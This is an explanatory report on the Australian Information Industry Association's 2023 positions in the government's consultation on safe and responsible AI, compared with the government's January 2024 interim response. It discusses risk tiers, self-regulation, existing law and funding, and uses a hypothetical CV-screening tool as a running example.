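# The Australian Information Industry Association's 2023 submission on safe and responsible AI

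## The June 2023 consultation and the association that answered it

In 2023 the Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA), a not-for-profit body that represents technology companies to government, sent the Australian government a submission on how the country should govern artificial intelligence (AI). It was one of more than 500 replies to a discussion paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published on 1 June. The department had not yet decided whether Australia needed a law specific to AI or could rely on existing laws. Many AIIA members make, sell or install systems that new rules would cover, so the submission shows what companies that would have to comply wanted from the government before it decided. The government's interim response to all the submissions, published in January 2024, raised the prospect of mandatory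 duties for some uses of AI.

### The association

Bill Wells, managing director of the computer maker Sperry Univac, founded the AIIA in 1978 as the Australian Computer Equipment Suppliers' Association. According to the AIIA's own history, Wells thought the industry needed common views on matters that affected all of it. The association had 21 member companies when it incorporated in 1981, and it took its present name in 1985 as the sector broadened. By 2008 it had almost 500 members, as IDM reported in *The AIIA Turns 30* (2008).

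The AIIA's members include multinational software and hardware companies, large Australian firms, telecommunications companies, data centres, consultancies, start-ups, universities and some government agencies. The association says that 87% of its members are small and medium Australian businesses. Its *Submission to the Select Committee on adopting Artificial Intelligence* (2024), signed by its chief executive, Simon Bush, also claims that it represents around 90% of the more than one million people who work in Australian technology. The first figure counts companies and the second presumably counts their employees, so a modest number of very large employers could account for most of the people represented. Members fund the association through fees that rise with the size of their Australian workforce, according to AIIA's *About Membership*. Large employers therefore pay more each, but a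 multinational's staff abroad do not count towards its fee.

When the department began to discuss duties on AI, the association had to speak for members that a new rule would affect at different stages: a company that trains a large model overseas, a consultancy that installs it in a bank, and a ten-person firm that builds a product on top of it. The large firms do not necessarily write the association's policy.

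In March 2023, two months before the discussion paper appeared, the AIIA and the accounting firm KPMG published a guide to the use and adoption of AI.

### What prompted the discussion paper

ChatGPT had been public for about six months when the paper came out. On the same day, the industry and science minister, Ed Husic, released a report on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) that he had commissioned from the National Science and Technology Council. In the media release for the launch, *Safe and responsible AI*, Husic called the use of AI "a balancing act the whole world is grappling with" and pointed to $41 million in the latest budget for the National AI Centre and a programme to help smaller businesses adopt AI responsibly.

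The department was concerned about misinformation, deepfakes that could influence elections, chatbots that encourage self-harm, discrimination learned from biased data, confident errors ("hallucinations") and the loss of privacy. It also raised the concern that companies that own large, rich data sets may be able to keep rivals out, which the law firm Cornwalls quoted in *Mind the Gap*.

Besides these harms, the department had an economic concern. Investment in AI was growing, but few Australian organisations had adopted it, which the department blamed on low public trust. *An AI balancing act* (2023), the first of two articles by the MinterEllison lawyers Vanessa Mellis and Michael Thomas, explains the reasoning that people will not use AI if they distrust it, and that rules that visibly control the risks should make them more willing. On this view, regulation is partly a way to increase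 adoption. A technology association can accept that argument in principle and still object to almost any particular rule as too heavy. The department also described Australia as a "relatively small open economy" that would do best to keep its rules in line with those of larger markets.

### Definitions and scope

The department defined its terms broadly, according to Cornwalls' account. AI meant any product or service that uses AI techniques, from simple rules-based algorithms, which follow parameters that people set, to neural networks, which learn patterns from data. The department also included automated decision-making, where software makes or helps to make a decision about someone, even if the software contains no AI. It also defined machine learning, generative AI, large language models (the kind behind ChatGPT) and multimodal foundation models, which handle images or sound as well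 as text. "Governance" included voluntary measures as well as regulation.

A definition of AI that covers even simple rules-based algorithms leaves out very little commercial software. The government therefore had to rely mainly on the definition of risk to separate what it would regulate from what it would leave alone.

The Australian Government excluded national security, intellectual property, purely military uses, and effects on jobs and skills from the paper. It included technology with both civilian and military uses.

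### Existing law, new law or neither

Australia had no statute specific to AI in 2023, but many existing laws applied to it. Gizmodo Australia's *Your 5-Minute Explainer on the Challenges (and Solutions)* (2023) lists ten areas of law that the department identified, including privacy, consumer protection, copyright, discrimination, online safety and criminal law. Most of these laws are technology-neutral, meaning they apply to conduct or harm whatever technology someone uses. For instance, the facial recognition company Clearview AI breached Australia's general privacy law when it scraped people's biometric data from the internet without telling them. AI was also subject to laws for particular sectors, such as medical devices, motor vehicles and financial services, and since 2019 the government had offered eight voluntary ethics principles.

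The main weakness of relying on such law is that much of it is applied after someone has suffered harm and complained. Ex-ante regulation is meant "to limit harms before they occur", in the words of the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024). It might require a developer to test a system, or have an outsider test it, before release. Ex-ante rules need not be specific to AI; medical-device law, for example, already requires manufacturers to satisfy a regulator before they sell a device, whether or not it contains AI.

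The department's options ranged from voluntary to regulatory, and Mellis and Thomas review them in their second article. A dedicated AI act, or amendments to existing acts, stood at the regulatory end, with penalties for those who did not comply. This would give companies certainty and the public some confidence, but a statute is slow to change and could discourage firms from bringing new technology to Australia. Industry codes were towards the voluntary end. Companies can write and revise these quickly, and a code becomes co-regulation when legislation backs it with penalties. The options in between were technical standards, principles for existing regulators to apply in their own sectors, "sandboxes" in which firms could experiment under supervision, independent testing, and requirements to tell people when they are dealing with AI. The department also listed outright bans. A measure could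 start as voluntary and become law later, as the United Kingdom then planned for its own AI principles.

James North, of the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth, compared foreign models of AI regulation in *Calculated risk* (2023). The United Kingdom proposed no AI-specific law and wanted its regulators to apply five principles through their existing powers. China was writing separate rules for particular uses, such as the technology behind deepfakes. North placed the risk-based approach, in which duties grow with the potential harm of each use of AI, between these two as a "Goldilocks" model. The label is slightly misleading, because risk-based regulation can be strict or light. The European Union's version was a large dedicated statute, but a voluntary checklist with more steps for riskier systems would also be risk-based. Supporting the approach therefore does not settle how much of it should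 be compulsory, and the department asked about the two separately.

### The three draft tiers

The department attached a "possible draft" of a risk-based framework to the paper. The draft had three tiers, with duties that became stricter from one tier to the next. The fullest outlines come from two law firms, King & Wood Mallesons in *Have your say on the regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Australia* and Sidley in *Australian Government Commences Public Consultation on National Regulatory Framework* (2023). The table combines these outlines with examples from Mellis and Thomas.

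| Tier | Impacts | Main duties | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Minor: "limited, reversible or brief" | Basic self-assessment, a general explanation, user training, internal monitoring | Spam filters, chess programs, ordinary customer-service chatbots |
| Medium | High: "ongoing and difficult to reverse" | Detailed self-assessment, plain-language notices, human involvement at meaningful points, recurring training, frequent monitoring | Preliminary credit checks on business loan applicants, chatbots for emergency services, tools for hiring and evaluating employees |
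| High | Very high: "systemic, irreversible or perpetual" | Impact assessment with peer review by external experts, published explanations, external audits | Surgical robots, self-driving cars that make real-time decisions, safety-related car components |

The main practical difference is between medium and high risk. A company largely checks its own work up to medium risk, but at high risk outsiders take part in the checks and some of the results become public.

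The wording that marks this break is loose. "Difficult to reverse" is hard to distinguish from "irreversible", and the three descriptions cover a harm's size, spread and duration but not its likelihood. The surgical robot and the self-driving car are easy to classify because both can kill someone, but they are less useful as guides to software whose harm is not physical. A system's tier can also depend on context. Sidley noted that a chatbot that only directs customers to services sits in the low tier, but could become high-risk in a medical setting if the process it follows discriminates against vulnerable people.

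The duties also raised practical doubts. The department conceded that human sign-off might be too burdensome for systems that make large numbers of decisions, and North observed that this may describe a large portion of AI in use. North also questioned whether anyone can truly explain the decisions of the more advanced systems, whatever the law requires.

### A CV-screening tool

Suppose an Australian firm sells software that reads job applications, scores them and passes the best twenty to a recruiter. The software counts as AI under the department's definition even if it does little more than match keywords. The draft examples put hiring tools in the medium tier, so somebody would have to carry out a detailed self-assessment, tell applicants in plain language that software is reading their CVs, keep a person involved at meaningful points, train the recruiters repeatedly and monitor the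 results. The firm would not need an external auditor.

If the tiers are applied by their description instead of the examples, the department's own words can be used to argue for either the low or the high tier. A vendor might argue for the low tier because one rejection looks limited, since the applicant can try elsewhere. But if forty employers buy the same tool and it marks down people with a gap in their work history, the same applicants are rejected forty times, probably without learning why. That begins to look systemic, and a lawyer for the applicants could make a respectable case for the high tier.

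The European Union's proposed AI Act instead listed particular uses as high-risk, including recruitment. If Australia had copied that list into its draft framework, the CV tool would have moved up a tier without any change to the software, and the firm would have faced external peer review, published explanations and audits. (The AIIA counted recruitment systems as high-risk when it wrote to the Senate committee in 2024.) A multinational can spread such costs over many countries, but a small vendor may not be able to. Small vendors would also gain from a clear list, however, because they are the least able to pay for legal advice on what "systemic" means. King & Wood Mallesons also warned that multinationals would put Australia in the "too hard" basket if its rules did not fit with those elsewhere.

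It also matters who has to comply. The vendor knows how the tool works and the employer knows how it is used, but if the tool runs on a third company's large language model, that company may know nothing about the recruitment. The draft tiers classify uses of AI, and a general-purpose model has many uses. North warned that because many products share the same underlying model, careless drafting could make several firms do the same compliance work, perhaps under inconsistent rules.

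### Twenty questions and five hundred answers

The department put these problems to the public in 20 questions, which Cornwalls reproduces in full. The first was whether respondents agreed with the definitions. Others covered which risks existing law did not address, what Australia could borrow from other countries, whether government and business should face different rules, and whether any uses of AI should be banned. The draft was more open on bans than the European proposal, which prohibited anything in a separate category of "unacceptable" risk.

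The last seven of the 20 questions concerned the risk-based approach, and North took their number as a sign that the government already favoured it. These questions covered, among other things, whether the approach suited organisations of every size and how it might apply to large language models. The final question mattered most for a body like the AIIA. It was whether the approach should be voluntary or compulsory, and whether it should apply to developers, deployers (the organisations that put a system to use) or both.

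Respondents originally had eight weeks, to 26 July 2023, but the consultation stayed open until 4 August. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources received over 500 submissions, and heard from 345 people at virtual town halls and more than 200 at roundtables. The submissions were online by 22 September, when the Copyright Agency announced them in *Submissions on Safe and Responsible AI available online* (2023). HSF Kramer, a law firm that also made a submission, counted 448 published submissions. Since the government says it published everything that was not confidential, at least fifty or so respondents must have asked for confidentiality.

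Individuals made about a fifth of the submissions, more than any other group. The AIIA's submission was one of many, and Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI also made their own. The government later reported that industry groups mostly wanted to strengthen existing laws, while consumer groups and academics were more likely to ask for new ones.

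## What the association asked for in 2023

The AIIA's submission does not appear on the department's consultation hub, on the association's website or in press reports from July to September 2023, and neither does any page confirming that the association lodged it. The association's position that year therefore has to be drawn from a pre-budget statement, the March guide with KPMG, a public statement in early June and a member survey from the same month. The pre-budget statement and the guide predate the discussion paper, so they cannot be replies to its draft tiers. KPMG's *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2023), which the firm submitted separately in August, gives only KPMG's views.

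### The statement of June 2023

On 5 June, four days after the discussion paper came out, GovTech Review reported the association's position in *AIIA urges industry and government collaboration on AI* (2023). Simon Bush, the chief executive, accepted that AI posed "regulatory and social challenges". The association worried about a knee-jerk response by regulators who had not worked with industry or academics, while generative AI was immature and nobody fully understood its uses. Bush called for "flexible guardrails" that government and industry would set together and adapt as the technology spread across sectors.

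The argument that the technology was immature is somewhat persuasive for chatbots, since a detailed rule on ChatGPT drafted in mid-2023 would probably have become outdated. It is much weaker for software that screens job applicants, which employers had used for years and which had already failed in well-known ways.

For many existing uses, Bush argued instead that "self-applied frameworks can be effective" in sectors such as transport and health. These are odd examples, because medical devices and motor vehicles already have to meet safety rules before sale, and the department's draft put surgical robots and self-driving cars in its top tier. Bush may have meant that companies can manage the remaining risks themselves where there is already a strong regulator. That position is reasonable, but it depends on pre-sale rules, which recruitment lacks.

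The association also urged Australia to align with international frameworks among "like-minded neighbours" and allies. It named AUKUS (Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the Quad (Australia, the United States, Japan and India). Alignment can help businesses because a company that sells in several countries saves money if one set of tests satisfies all of them. However, these are mainly security partnerships, and neither had common rules for civilian AI that Australia could have adopted. The European Union, which was close to passing a binding statute, belongs to neither, and the United Kingdom was then planning no AI-specific law. The choice of partners therefore favoured lighter regulation, whether or not the association intended that.

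The AIIA's most concrete request was for an AI register. GovTech Review reported that Bush wanted it to make the use of AI more transparent and to "dispel bias or harm". It is not clear who would have had to register. FST Media's account of the pre-budget statement mentions the register next to governance rules for government agencies, which suggests a list of the government's own systems, but ABC News describes a national register in *Two-thirds of Australians say not enough being done*. A compulsory national register would have placed a new duty on the AIIA's own members, and Bush's condition was that the register should not create "roadblocks for industry growth".

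### *Navigating AI* and the case for self-regulation

The fullest statement of the association's thinking is *Navigating AI*, the guide it launched with KPMG in March. Grandy, Joshi and colleagues reviewed how Australia and other countries regulated AI and gave guidance to businesses in fields from logistics and mining to banking and social media. They also wanted to continue the discussion about appropriate regulation. Dean Grandy, the first of the five authors, was a partner at KPMG, which sells advice on managing AI risk.

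KPMG's *Navigating AI* (2023), the web page for its guide, states that AI has no single authoritative definition. The guide treats AI as an umbrella term for techniques that let machines do what normally requires human intelligence, such as recognising patterns, handling language and making decisions. The department's scope was wider because it also included automated decisions by software that doesn't use AI.

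This difference matters for Robodebt, the government scheme that used automation to raise unlawful debts against people on welfare. KPMG and the AIIA held events around the country in 2023 to discuss the guide, and speakers often brought up the royal commission into the scheme. KPMG's record of the events, also titled *Navigating AI* (2023), concludes that AI "played no role" and that the fault lay in automation without an accountable person who could step in. That seems right as a description of the software. But a law limited to AI in the guide's sense might not have covered Robodebt, the country's best-known example of automated harm, even though the type of software made little difference to the people who received the debts.

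The guide came with a second document, *A Checklist for Trustworthy AI*. Its six headings are organisational alignment, ethics, legal matters, data, algorithms and security. They come from a framework that KPMG had developed with the University of Queensland, according to iTnews' *How governments and businesses can build trust*. The checklist is meant for organisations that develop, buy or use AI, so it would apply to both the vendor of a CV-screening tool and the employer using it. KPMG's advice includes making a senior executive responsible for AI, keeping track of every system and its uses, training staff and auditing algorithms routinely.

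The two documents dealt with the "need for self-regulation", as Bushell-Embling (2023) reported in *AIIA publishes navigating AI report*. Organisations were to take the lead in making sure that they designed and used AI in an informed and transparent way, while governments would be "an active enabler and adopter". The reason was largely economic. Bush cited a projection that AI "alongside other digital technologies" would add $315 billion to the economy by 2028, and argued that Australia would need confident adoption to get there. (By June Bush was attributing the whole $315 billion to AI.)

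Self-regulation has advantages, because companies know their own systems better than a regulator does and can revise a checklist in weeks. But a vendor that voluntarily works through a checklist's six headings and audits its algorithms was probably fairly careful already, and nothing obliges a careless competitor to do the same.

The AIIA pointed out that only about a third of Australians were willing to trust AI, and concluded that guardrails were needed to build confidence. But ABC News reported, from the association's own work with KPMG, that Australians expected regulation and wanted an independent regulator to monitor AI. Two-thirds thought there were too few laws to prevent its abuse. iTnews' *Better regulation needed to drive trust in AI* reports that KPMG's research with the University of Queensland found that institutional safeguards and regulatory frameworks had the biggest effect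 on public attitudes, and concluded that an appropriate legal framework was "a critical first step". If distrust holds back adoption, and law does most to reduce distrust, then a voluntary checklist is a weak remedy for the problem the association had identified.

KPMG and the AIIA seem to have recognised some of this. According to ABC News, their report recommended a new AI authority as well as the register. The authority would fit comfortably with self-regulation if it only published guidance, but not if it could inspect and penalise companies. The AIIA asked for the register again in June, but GovTech Review's account of that statement doesn't mention an authority.

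### How far existing law goes

*Navigating AI* also contains a table of Australian laws that apply to harms from AI. The AIIA reprinted the table in its May 2024 submission to the Senate, where it argued that Australia's mostly technology-neutral law was "already reasonably exhaustive" in addressing such harms. The table shows that the association was collecting material for this argument before the consultation began.

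Much of the argument is sound. A department spokesperson confirmed in iTnews' *What AI regulation might look like in Australia* that AI applications had to comply with existing general and sector-specific laws. DP-REG, a forum of the communications, competition, privacy and online safety regulators, explained in its own submission how its members' existing frameworks applied to AI. A discrimination law still applies when the software changes, and a second law on the same conduct could create duplicate or conflicting duties. Many respondents mainly wanted clarity. In *AI regulation in Australia*, Donna Bartlett of Deloitte reviewed a selection of submissions and found a common wish, consistent across finance and health, for guidance on how current laws apply and for a check on gaps before any new legislation.

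Not all the bodies that agreed existing law applies to AI thought it was enough, however. In 2024 the AIIA named the Law Council of Australia, the national body for lawyers, among those whose submissions supported its view. The Law Council's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* opposes a comprehensive AI Act. But the council also wanted to expand current laws and add "where necessary, new targeted legislation", and it thought a voluntary code would be insufficient on its own. The Australian Human Rights Commission, in *Australia Needs AI Regulation*, called the existing regulatory environment "patchwork at best".

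Much of this law also acts only after the harm, as the CV-screening example shows. Suppose that many of the people the forty employers' tool marks down for a gap in their work history are women who stopped work to care for children. *Bias by algorithm*, from Australian Business Lawyers & Advisors, explains that an employer whose recruitment system has such an effect may face a claim of indirect discrimination under Australian law, unless it can show that using the system was reasonable. That depends on how serious the disadvantage is, whether the employer could feasibly have reduced it, and whether it is proportionate to the employer's aim. It makes no difference that software did the sorting. Employers also remain responsible for how they use AI, as the law firm Clayton Utz notes in *Accountability in the AI workforce*.

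But nobody can use this protection until the vendor has sold the tool and employers have rejected people with it. One of those people has to find out that software scored her application, suspect that the gap was the reason, and get some evidence that others with gaps also did badly. She then brings a claim against one employer. Even if she wins, the other thirty-nine may still be using the tool, and the people they have turned away may never hear about the case.

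Researchers at the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S) raised this kind of difficulty with the department in their *Submission in response to the Discussion Paper on Safe and Responsible AI* (2023), which describes enforcement that depends on "under-resourced and over-worked regulators". The centre wanted better access to evidence, a larger role for unions and advocacy groups, and consideration of who should carry the burden of proof when several companies have contributed to a system.

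The best reply for the AIIA is that liability also encourages companies to prevent harm. An employer that fears a discrimination claim has a reason to test a recruiting tool, or to demand proof from the vendor that someone else has tested it. Companies sometimes find such faults themselves. Amazon abandoned an in-house recruiting tool after discovering that it disadvantaged women, as became public in 2018. The company had trained it on ten years of CVs that came mostly from men. But Amazon had unusual technical resources, and companies have less reason to fear liability when the injured person is unlikely to learn what happened.

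Existing law covers some faults more easily than others. Pursuit's *Discrimination by recruitment algorithms is a real problem* describes a case in the United States in which iTutor Group set its hiring system to reject women over 55 and men over 60. In Australia that would be plain age discrimination, and anyone who inspected the settings could have seen it. The article also describes a less obvious barrier, which is that people without a computer or much digital skill may be unable to complete an online application. Lack of digital skill is not a protected attribute like sex or age, so a claim would have to show that the barrier falls more heavily on a group the law does protect. HSF Kramer (2023) reported ADM+S's broader point that some harms from AI have no legal remedy.

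A pre-sale check for the work-history gap would have been simple. The vendor could submit pairs of CVs that are identical except for two years out of work and compare the scores. The self-assessment in the department's draft middle tier might have led the vendor to do this, but self-assessment has limits. ADM+S asked who would classify each system's risk, since some parties have an incentive to underestimate it, and HSF Kramer doubted in its own submission that anyone could predict every outcome. KPMG, the AIIA's partner, recommends screening for bias before launch and monitoring it for as long as the system is in use. It therefore agreed that checks before harm are worthwhile, and the disagreement with ADM+S was over whether the law should require them.

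### Skills, funding and the government as a user

The association's requests on national AI capability were mostly about money and people. Before the May 2023 budget, it asked the government to "fast-track" AI grants that had been held up for two years, as InnovationAus reported in *AIIA urges govt to lift game on AI as industry frustration grows*. The previous government had set aside $124 million for AI in 2021–22, including $55.7 million for grants and $53.8 million for a National AI Centre. The request was modest, since the grant money was already in that earlier budget. The association wanted the government to fund 13 areas, including AI, cybersecurity and quantum technology, and justified the spending by citing the national aim of becoming a leading digital economy by 2030.

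The budget provided $101.2 million over five years to help businesses adopt quantum technology and AI, according to King & Wood Mallesons' *Australian Federal Budget May 2023-24* (2023). The $41 million that Husic cited in June appears to be the AI share, for the National AI Centre and for adoption by smaller businesses. A new programme for critical technologies was to start with quantum computing. The association had wanted the government to fund both AI adoption and AI research. The package supported adoption but seems to have contained little for research.

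The AIIA's member survey, *Digital State of the Nation 2023* (2023), found that a shortage of skills was the most significant constraint on growth, at 44%, and that AI skills were the hardest to find in Australia. Concern about access to finance had jumped from 7% to 25%, and concern about regulation and red tape had risen by 14%, but both still ranked below skills. Light regulation alone would not have given these companies the engineers they lacked.

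Finally, the AIIA wanted the government to be a leading user of AI. Bush argued that the public would gain confidence in the technology if agencies adopted it safely. The association's members also sell technology to government, so they would benefit directly. In Robodebt, however, the government's use of automation damaged trust. The AIIA's pre-budget statement paired adoption with governance rules for agencies, which would have put firmer controls on public bodies than the self-applied frameworks Bush favoured for many uses in industry. One can defend that difference because a person on welfare cannot switch to another agency, but the same argument applies to some private uses, since a job applicant cannot choose the employer's screening software.

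## The government's interim response of January 2024

The Australian Government published its interim response to the consultation on 17 January 2024. It concluded that existing laws probably did not do enough to prevent harm from AI, and that the remedies after harm also needed work. It would therefore consider mandatory guardrails, its term for duties on organisations that develop or deploy AI, in "legitimate, high-risk settings". Low-risk uses would continue "largely unimpeded". For example, it saw no need for regulators to respond to AI that monitors biodiversity or automates a company's internal processes.

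The government considered rules specific to AI mainly because of the technology's speed and scale. In its view, AI systems act and decide so quickly that they make some harms worse and others irreversible. For example, a biased CV-screening tool used by forty companies could turn people away at all of them, while a prejudiced recruiter can do so at only one.

### What the guardrails might require

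The possible guardrails concerned testing, transparency and accountability. Developers might have to test a system before and after release, sometimes with independent experts, and keep auditing it. They might have to disclose when people are dealing with AI, and publish information about a system's limits and training data. Organisations might have to give particular staff responsibility for AI safety and train the people who build or use the systems. Husic added certification to the possibilities in *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*.

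Any of this would apply to the vendor of the CV tool only if the tool counted as high risk, and the government postponed defining that term. It described the European Union's list of high-risk uses and Canada's bill, which left the definition to later regulations and relied in the meantime on principles such as the severity of the harm. The government's own shorthand for high risk was harm that is "difficult or impossible to reverse". The June 2023 draft had used "difficult to reverse" for medium risk and "irreversible" for high risk. Read literally, the new phrase would move some medium-risk uses into the high-risk category, and hiring tools were obvious candidates. The government probably did not intend the phrase as a legal test, since it promised more work on the definition.

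The government had also not firmly decided to impose guardrails. In one passage of the response it planned to consider "what" mandatory safeguards were appropriate, and in another "whether" they were. It formally committed to consult on "the case for and the form of" new duties. King & Wood Mallesons' *Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI* nevertheless concluded that the government would regulate rather than rely on voluntary commitments alone. The government had not yet chosen between amending existing laws and some other approach.

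Husic told reporters that he hoped to have both the mandatory and voluntary measures in place by the end of 2024, according to Information Age's *Industry reacts to govt's safe AI plan*. The response itself contained no timetable, and David Coleman, the opposition's communications spokesman, dismissed it as a "vanilla booklet". Coleman had a point about timing, since a company reading the document in January 2024 could tell the direction of policy but not which duties to prepare for or when.

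### Voluntary measures and other laws

The government committed to some steps that needed no new law, including a voluntary AI Safety Standard that the National AI Centre would work on with industry. Businesses had complained that they could not navigate a "plethora" of AI principles and frameworks, and the standard was to turn these into practical steps in one place.

The department would also discuss with industry the voluntary labelling and watermarking of AI-generated content in high-risk settings. Voluntary labels would help honest publishers show where their material came from, but would do little about deepfakes, because people who make them to deceive have no reason to label them.

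A temporary expert group would advise on options for the mandatory guardrails. Many respondents had asked for a permanent advisory body, which the government said it might consider later.

Other reforms were already under way in privacy, online safety, misinformation and automated vehicles. The government would try to build on existing mandatory rules in high-risk settings, so a maker of medical devices, for example, would not necessarily face a second set. Some respondents had suggested banning social scoring, behavioural manipulation and widespread real-time facial recognition, but the government's list of actions included no bans.

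### Comparison with the AIIA's requests

The table compares these decisions with what the AIIA wanted in its public statements of 2023 and its work with KPMG.

| AIIA's position in 2023 | Government's position in January 2024 |
|---|---|
| Flexible guardrails that government and industry set together | Consultation with industry and the community on guardrails, which might be mandatory in high-risk settings |
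| Self-applied frameworks for many existing uses, including transport and health | Little or no intervention in low-risk uses; possible duties in high-risk ones |
| More guidelines for adopting AI | A voluntary AI Safety Standard |
| An AI register | No register; possible public reporting on what systems can and cannot do |
| A new AI authority, in the report with KPMG | A temporary expert group |
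| Alignment with allies, especially AUKUS and the Quad | Rules that work with those of other countries; follow-up to the Bletchley Declaration |
| Faster AI grants, and funding for research and adoption | Money already in the 2023–24 budget; consideration of an AI Investment Plan |
| Government as a leading user of AI, with governance rules for agencies | Continued work by a taskforce on AI in the public service |

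The government's response was closest to the AIIA's position on low-risk uses and guidance for business, and further from its preference for self-regulation. The government reported that respondents broadly considered voluntary commitments insufficient for systems that could cause harm. It kept a voluntary standard, but presented it as a step to take while it considered compulsory rules.

The AIIA welcomed the response in a statement headlined "AIIA Supports Government's Risk Based Framework to AI Regulation" and said it looked forward to working with the government on defining high-risk uses. It cited a finding that 71% of Australians thought the government should create guardrails. Bush said industry would judge regulation a success if it built public trust and encouraged investment in Australian AI.

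The release also quoted a passage from *Navigating AI*, the March 2023 guide, that is hard to reconcile with the case for relying on existing law. According to the guide, existing laws might impose liability for harm, but they "do not proactively ensure that AI solutions are designed and used safely". The government reached nearly the same conclusion ten months later. KPMG and the AIIA had therefore recognised the gap before the consultation began, but they also described the existing rules as "inherently inflexible" and an impediment to AI development, which helps explain why they preferred self-regulation. The government instead began to consider compulsory duties.

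The government and the AIIA agreed in principle on international alignment, but the likely partners had changed since Bush named AUKUS and the Quad. In November 2023 Australia signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety with the European Union and 27 other countries, including China, and the government's response reviewed developments in the European Union, the United States and Canada. The AIIA's January release welcomed alignment with international frameworks "wherever possible" and warned against Australia becoming a "regulatory AI island", but named no partners. The European Union had reached political agreement on its AI Act in December, so aligning with other countries could now mean stricter rules as easily as lighter ones.

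### Funding already in the budget

The government said the 2023–24 budget included $75.7 million for AI. The largest item was $34.5 million to continue two graduate programmes that train AI and technology specialists. Another $21.6 million expanded the National AI Centre, and $17 million went to AI Adopt, a programme of centres that help smaller businesses use AI. These three items add up to $73.1 million. The remaining $2.6 million matches the National AI Centre's 2023–24 share of money from the 2021–22 budget, so the total appears to include some funding that an earlier government had announced.

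Without the graduate programmes, the figure is $41.2 million, almost certainly the $41 million that Husic cited when the discussion paper came out. The larger January total therefore did not mean that the government had increased AI funding after reading the submissions. In June 2023, iTnews' *Gov starts to consider Australian AI regulation* described the consultation as building on that year's budget.

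The money addressed some of the AIIA's concerns. Its members had named skills as their main constraint, and nearly half of the funding was for training graduates. But the sum was small compared with private investment in Australian AI, which the government put at $1.9 billion for 2022. The government promised only to explore further ways of supporting AI, "including the need for an AI Investment Plan". It had not yet decided whether a plan was necessary or how much to spend. Bush was still asking for "significant AI industry and skills funding" in January.

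### What other respondents argued

The AIIA's views were common among industry groups. According to the government, these groups preferred amendments and guidance, while consumer and academic groups tended to want new laws. Communications Alliance (2023), the main body for telecommunications companies, also thought general AI legislation was premature, because nobody yet knew exactly what they would be regulating. It recommended taking a voluntary or "light-touch" approach, using existing laws where possible, analysing gaps thoroughly before making any new laws, and aligning with international standards. It also saw merit in Australia not taking a leading role in AI regulation.

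InnovationAus' *Tech Council balks at EU-style AI Act* reports that the Tech Council of Australia, whose members include Google and Microsoft, opposed both a standalone AI act and a single AI regulator. The council warned that adding technology-specific rules to existing law could drive investment offshore. But it accepted that some new guardrails were necessary, and thought regulators should focus on higher-risk uses such as facial recognition and government services that deal with the public.

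The Communications Alliance also argued on principle that the law should not restrict something done with AI if it allows the same thing by other means. Its example was the European proposal to ban AI that uses subliminal techniques to distort people's behaviour in harmful ways. Gambling advertisements may do this without AI, and the ban would not cover them. This is a good argument against some AI-specific bans, but it is less persuasive against a duty to test, because software can be tested in ways that people cannot. A vendor can run the paired-CV check on its tool before selling it, but an employer cannot run it on a human recruiter.

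Academic respondents did not all oppose what the AIIA and the Tech Council wanted, and one submission was close to much of it. In *Discussion Paper, 'Safe and responsible AI in Australia' Submission*, written for the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, Davis, Farthing and Santow (2023) supported a risk-based approach with technology-neutral law as the default. They would have added technology-specific rules only where neutral law was inadequate, as they thought it was for facial recognition.

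The main disagreement was over self-regulation. Davis and colleagues argued that government and industry had "over-relied" on measures such as ethical guidance, which had done little to change behaviour. They proposed an AI Commissioner to give independent advice, an assurance framework for private companies, and an Australian AI act that would not copy the European one. The commissioner resembles the authority the AIIA and KPMG had recommended, at least if that authority was only meant to advise.

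They also proposed a better test of risk than the department's draft tiers. It would start from people's legal rights and judge risk by how severe and how likely a harm was. Unwanted advertising for a soft drink would therefore count for much less than racial discrimination in a home loan application. The CV tool is like the home loan example because it can deny someone an opportunity on illegal grounds.

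One of their examples shows that existing law can punish harm done with an algorithm but does not always prevent it. In 2020 the Federal Court found that Trivago, a hotel comparison site, had misled customers by claiming to help them find the cheapest rates. Its algorithm gave significant weight to the booking sites that paid Trivago the most per click. The regulator won under the law on misleading customers, without needing a rule about algorithms. Trivago had to pay $44.7 million in penalties, but customers had already overpaid by $38 million.

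The Gradient Institute, a research organisation, objected to the risk-based approach itself. Its *Submission response to AI regulation discussion paper* (2023) said the draft did not match controls to the particular risks of each application. A risk tier determines how strict the controls are, but systems in the same tier can need different controls. For example, a hiring tool needs tests for bias, while an emergency chatbot above all needs to give correct instructions. The institute also complained that the paper ignored the public safety risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems.

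The government listed poor handling of context among the limitations respondents had identified in the risk-based approach, but it kept the approach. It also recognised that it might need specific obligations for developers of frontier models.

### Whether the AIIA influenced the response

Much of what the AIIA welcomed in January 2024 was already government policy, or close to it, before the association could respond to the discussion paper. The paper itself contained the draft risk-based approach and argued for keeping in line with larger markets, and the budget funding had been announced in May 2023. Support from respondents may have made the government more confident in these choices, but it was not their source.

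In its sample of submissions, HSF Kramer found that Google, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI all backed a risk-based approach, and the government described a consensus. The government would very probably have reached the same conclusion on this point without the AIIA's support.

Other organisations were readier to link the government's response to their own advocacy. Bran Black, chief executive of the Business Council of Australia, said the council had always wanted a risk-based approach that used existing laws where possible, and that it was good to see the government had "heard this message". The Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering pointed out in *Safe and Responsible AI report welcome but action can start today* (2024) that its submission had recommended both expert testing and public reporting on the use of AI, which the government was now considering. The AIIA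 made no such claim in its release. It said it had advocated government-led AI principles, a national strategy and industry funding since 2017, but did not mention a submission to the consultation.

The main text of the response names several respondents, but not the AIIA. The government quoted UNICEF, the industry body Insurtech Australia and Professor Rocky Scopelliti. It also based a diagram of how harms arise during AI development on the submission from the ADM+S research centre. *ADM+S research cited in Australian Government's Interim Response* (Campbell, 2024) reported this as a success for the centre. Officials clearly read the ADM+S submission closely, but the citation is weak evidence of influence over policy, because the diagram helped to describe the problem and did not settle what to do about it. Similarly, the lack of a citation does not show that officials ignored the AIIA.

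The government did not take up the register, the AIIA's most distinctive request. Requests that few others made are a better test of the submission's influence. OpenAI had suggested registration and licensing, but only for future generations of foundation models, which is narrower than a general register of AI in use.

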